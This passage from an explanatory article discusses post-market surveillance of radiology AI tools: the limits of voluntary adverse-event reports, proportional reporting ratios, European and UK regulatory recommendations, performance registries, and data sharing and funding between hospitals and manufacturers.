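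MAUDE therefore contains few or no reports for most imaging AI tools, but this is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Carey reports that very few radiologists may even raise a problem with a vendor. At the congress session she covered, Hugh Harvey argued that all discrepancies need to be reported, including harmless ones. He estimated that they occur in up to 5% to 10% of examinations, so a hospital with 20,000 AI-processed examinations a year could have 1,000 to 2,000 discrepancies. That is too many to investigate individually, so counts by type of error would be more useful to the manufacturer, along with full details of the serious cases.

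### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The FDA warns users of MAUDE that its reports can't establish how often an event occurs, partly because the database doesn't record how often people use each device. Suppose MAUDE contains 30 reports of missed bleeds for tool A, which has processed 3 million scans, and 6 for tool B, which has processed 100,000. Tool A has more reports, but its rate is one per 100,000 scans, compared with six for tool B.

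These rates still count only the errors that users report. If A's users report 1% of its misses and B's users report 10%, A has missed 3,000 bleeds and B has missed 60. That is 1 per 1,000 scans for A and 0.6 for B, so A is worse after all. To compare the tools, an investigator needs the number of scans and the share of errors that users report, which is much harder to find out.

Manufacturers often know how many scans their tools process. The British regulations require most of them to write a periodic safety update report that estimates, where practicable, how often customers use the device. Manufacturers of class IIa devices must update the report at least every two years. Radiology AI usually falls in this class in Europe, according to Hillis and colleagues. Manufacturers send the report to the approved body that certified the device, if there is one, and to the MHRA on request. The regulations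 don't require them to send hospitals a copy, but a hospital can ask for the usage figures in its contract.

Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects, because they rarely know how many people took a drug. One solution is to compare the mix of problems rather than the number of reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of one product's reports that mention a problem by the same share for all other products. Here is an invented example for imaging AI:

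| | Missed findings | Other problems | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All other imaging AI | 80 | 320 | 400 |

PRR = (20 / 40) / (80 / 400) = 2.5

Missed findings make up 2.5 times as large a share of reports for tool X as for the other tools, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 2.5. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) identified signals using a minimum of three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Tool X meets all three criteria, so an investigator should look at its missed findings first.

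This method could help find an unusual fault in an AI tool, such as results that repeatedly appear on the wrong side of the body. It is poorly suited to detecting general drift. If tool X gets worse in every respect and its reports double to 40 missed findings and 40 other problems, its PRR is still 2.5. The method can detect a change in the kind of error if people report the new kind.

The comparison group can also distort the PRR. If one manufacturer filed 4,000 reports about poor image quality, missed findings would make up only 80 of the 4,400 reports on tools other than X, or 1.8%. A tool with one missed finding in ten reports would then have a PRR of 5.5, although nothing about it is unusual. A few devices dominate MAUDE, so this could easily happen. Triage and measurement tools also fail in different ways, so an investigator should compare tools that do the same task, but there may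 be too few reports on those.

Hillis and colleagues point out that drug safety monitoring draws on more than voluntary reports. The FDA's Sentinel system uses health data from large groups of patients, including those who took a drug without problems, which provides the denominator that voluntary reports lack. For imaging AI, the closest equivalent would be a registry that records every examination.

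### The European Society of Radiology's recommendations

The European Society of Radiology published recommendations on surveillance in December 2025. Cuocolo and colleagues developed them using a modified Delphi study, in which experts rate a set of statements, the organisers revise those that lack support, and the experts rate them again. Two people with regulatory and imaging knowledge drafted 13 statements. Of the 16 members of the Society's informatics and AI groups invited to rate them, 14 completed both rounds. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panellists agreed with it. Eight passed in the first round and four more after revision.

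The third of the 12 statements is the most relevant to voluntary feedback. It recommends that institutions collect the data, for example through a semi-automated system with dedicated staff, instead of relying on individual physicians to volunteer it. Cuocolo and colleagues note that some manufacturers currently depend on periodic voluntary reports from customers, and want systematic collection to replace these reports.

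Several other statements describe what manufacturers should provide. The surveillance system should be ready on the day a tool goes live, and the manufacturer should update the system whenever it adds a function to the tool. The manufacturer should also present a review of the data to hospitals periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months. Every hospital that uses the tool should be able to request combined performance data from all sites. Monitoring AI that reconstructs images may require saving some images made without it, for comparison with its output.

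The panel also wants manufacturers to display the tool's baseline accuracy with 95% confidence intervals. This would be useful, but it can't replace a local baseline.

These are the opinions of 14 experts, all from the Society's own groups, and the study didn't test whether collection by institutions detects drift sooner. The case for the third statement is still strong, because a system that records every examination supplies a denominator and doesn't depend on who has time to fill in a form. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier statement from the Society, likewise recommends collecting performance data over larger populations while reducing the burden on users, and calls for infrastructure that tracks both AI use and possible adverse effects.

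### Changes under discussion

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. It accepted comments until 1 December. The agency presented the request as a basis for discussion, not as draft guidance, so the request didn't create any new duties.

Some in the industry have argued for exempting radiology AI from premarket 510(k) review. The FDA turned down those arguments, AuntMinnie reported in April 2026. An exemption would leave hospitals and manufacturers to find more of a tool's faults after installation, and the reporting system catches few of them. Replacing premarket review with post-market monitoring would be easier to defend if manufacturers had to provide complete performance data from every site, and if regulators could withdraw the exemption from any manufacturer that didn't.

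British reform has gone further, at least on paper. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose call for evidence received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, though people who answer such calls are probably more dissatisfied than average. The trade association techUK quotes the Commission's finding of support for "a national reporting system for AI incidents". Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* adds that many clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme already covers AI devices. This lack of awareness is a plausible reason for missing reports and would be easy to address.

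Hospitals would also need to hear what happened to their reports. According to the minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting, commissioners discussed giving professionals and providers better feedback about the incidents they report, and whether healthcare providers can monitor AI after deployment.

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) contains the 44 final recommendations, published on 10 September. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes two that would affect radiology departments directly. Recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information, and recommendation 28 calls for contracts that state the duties of the manufacturer and those of the healthcare provider. The government confirmed on 6 October 2026 that it would take forward all 44, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In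 Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law, so the 2024 regulations still apply.

### What registries add

Two professional bodies run registries for radiology AI. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI collects performance data, while the Royal College of Radiologists' AI registry records which departments use which tools.

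| | Assess-AI | Royal College of Radiologists' AI registry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | AI results, findings from radiology reports and details of the examinations | AI tools in use and where they are |
| Coverage | Started with bleeding in the head and pulmonary embolism | AI medical devices in general |
| Participation | Voluntary, but part of a recognition programme | Voluntary; departments notify the College |
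| Use in a drift investigation | Compare one site's results with those of other sites | Find other hospitals with the same tool |

The American recognition programme is called ARCH-AI. According to TechTarget's *Exploring ACR's AI quality assurance program for radiology*, departments attest that they meet its criteria, which cover governance, choice of tools, acceptance testing, local monitoring and participation in the registry. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology told TechTarget that the greatest remaining difficulty may be getting different systems to match the same disease and body part reliably. If one hospital's reports say "haemorrhage" and another's say "bleed", the registry has to count both as the same finding, or the hospitals' results will differ simply because of their wording.

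Neither College seems to have published a case in which its registry revealed drift, so the main argument for registries is still that pooling data from many hospitals provides enough cases sooner. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% requires nearly 700 pneumothorax cases. A hospital that sees 20 a month needs almost three years to collect that many, while 20 such hospitals together need less than two months.

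Pooling data across hospitals can also help to locate the cause. A scanner software upgrade is the likely cause if sensitivity falls only at hospitals that installed it, and a new AI version is the likely cause if sensitivity falls everywhere after its introduction. A single hospital often can't tell which change was responsible because it makes both within a few weeks.

But an average over all sites can hide a serious local problem. If 19 of the 20 hospitals have a sensitivity of 90% and one falls to 50%, the pooled figure is still 88%. A registry therefore has to report results by site, AI version and scanner. It also needs every site to define errors and settle disagreements the same way. Automation bias will affect the pooled figures too, and a larger sample won't remove it.

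Reports from different countries are also hard to pool because regulators may allow different versions of the same algorithm. Hillis and colleagues found that the European version of Annalise.ai's chest radiograph tool detected 124 findings, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithm for only five. The European version could also mark where a finding was, whereas the American one only indicated that it was present, so only radiologists using the European version could report a misplaced mark. Complaints would then differ because of what each regulator allowed, even if the underlying algorithm performed identically.

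The British registry can't provide any of these performance figures, but the hospital in the pneumothorax case could use it to find other trusts with the same tool and ask whether any of them has upgraded the same X-ray machine. If two others also saw their flag rate fall, the manufacturer would find it hard to dismiss the first hospital's result as a local fault. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to share audit findings in this way and publishes audit templates they can copy.

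### Data sharing and payment

To investigate a decline, a manufacturer needs the details in the hospital's error records and the number of examinations. For the pneumothorax case, the hospital could send a table with one row for each machine and period, giving the number of radiographs, flags, confirmed false alarms and confirmed misses. The table would contain no images or names, and it would be more informative than a folder of misses without the total number of radiographs. A federated platform like the one in the FAMOS study could calculate these counts inside each hospital.

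The manufacturer will usually want to see the missed cases as well. The hospital then has to remove identifying details from the file header and from any text printed on the image, and check that a rare condition combined with an exact date doesn't identify the patient. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges that privacy rules may also keep suppliers from getting complete data on ethnicity or deprivation. Without those data, a manufacturer can't tell whether its tool has become worse for one group of patients. A single hospital may have the data but too few cases to tell. The College recommends national or multicentre projects for such analyses rather than separate ones in each department.

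The contract should say whether the manufacturer may use the hospital's images only to investigate a fault or also to train a new version. It should also require the manufacturer to tell its customers about similar faults at other sites. The College suggests asking suppliers whether they collate incidents from all their sites and report them to customers. A hospital that buys several tools through one platform should also ask whether the platform company or the AI manufacturer produces the surveillance data, because each may assume the other does.

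Harvey argued at the 2026 congress that vendors should let radiologists send feedback on a case from within their normal workflow, and should work with PACS or AI marketplace companies if they can't build this themselves. That would save radiologists time, but someone in the hospital would still have to check the reports before they reach the manufacturer. At the earlier estimate of 90 minutes per 1,000 radiographs, a hospital that processes 20,000 a year would spend about 30 hours reviewing the flags for one tool, not counting audits.

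Hospitals have no standard way to recover that cost. Wald says the United States has no consistent payment model for AI in radiology, and that licence, implementation and maintenance costs there can be substantial. The Royal College of Radiologists calls funding essential for monitoring but doesn't say who should pay. The Commission's reforms could make the problem worse, since Mondaq expects continuous monitoring to place a greater burden on organisations that adopt AI.

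Manufacturers could reasonably pay part of the cost of collecting this information, because they have a legal duty to collect it and hospitals do much of the work. A discount on the licence fee would be the simplest method. The discount should depend on whether the hospital delivers complete data on time, including for months without errors. Basing it on the number of errors reported would give staff a reason to report doubtful cases, and basing it on good results would give them a reason to leave out bad ones.
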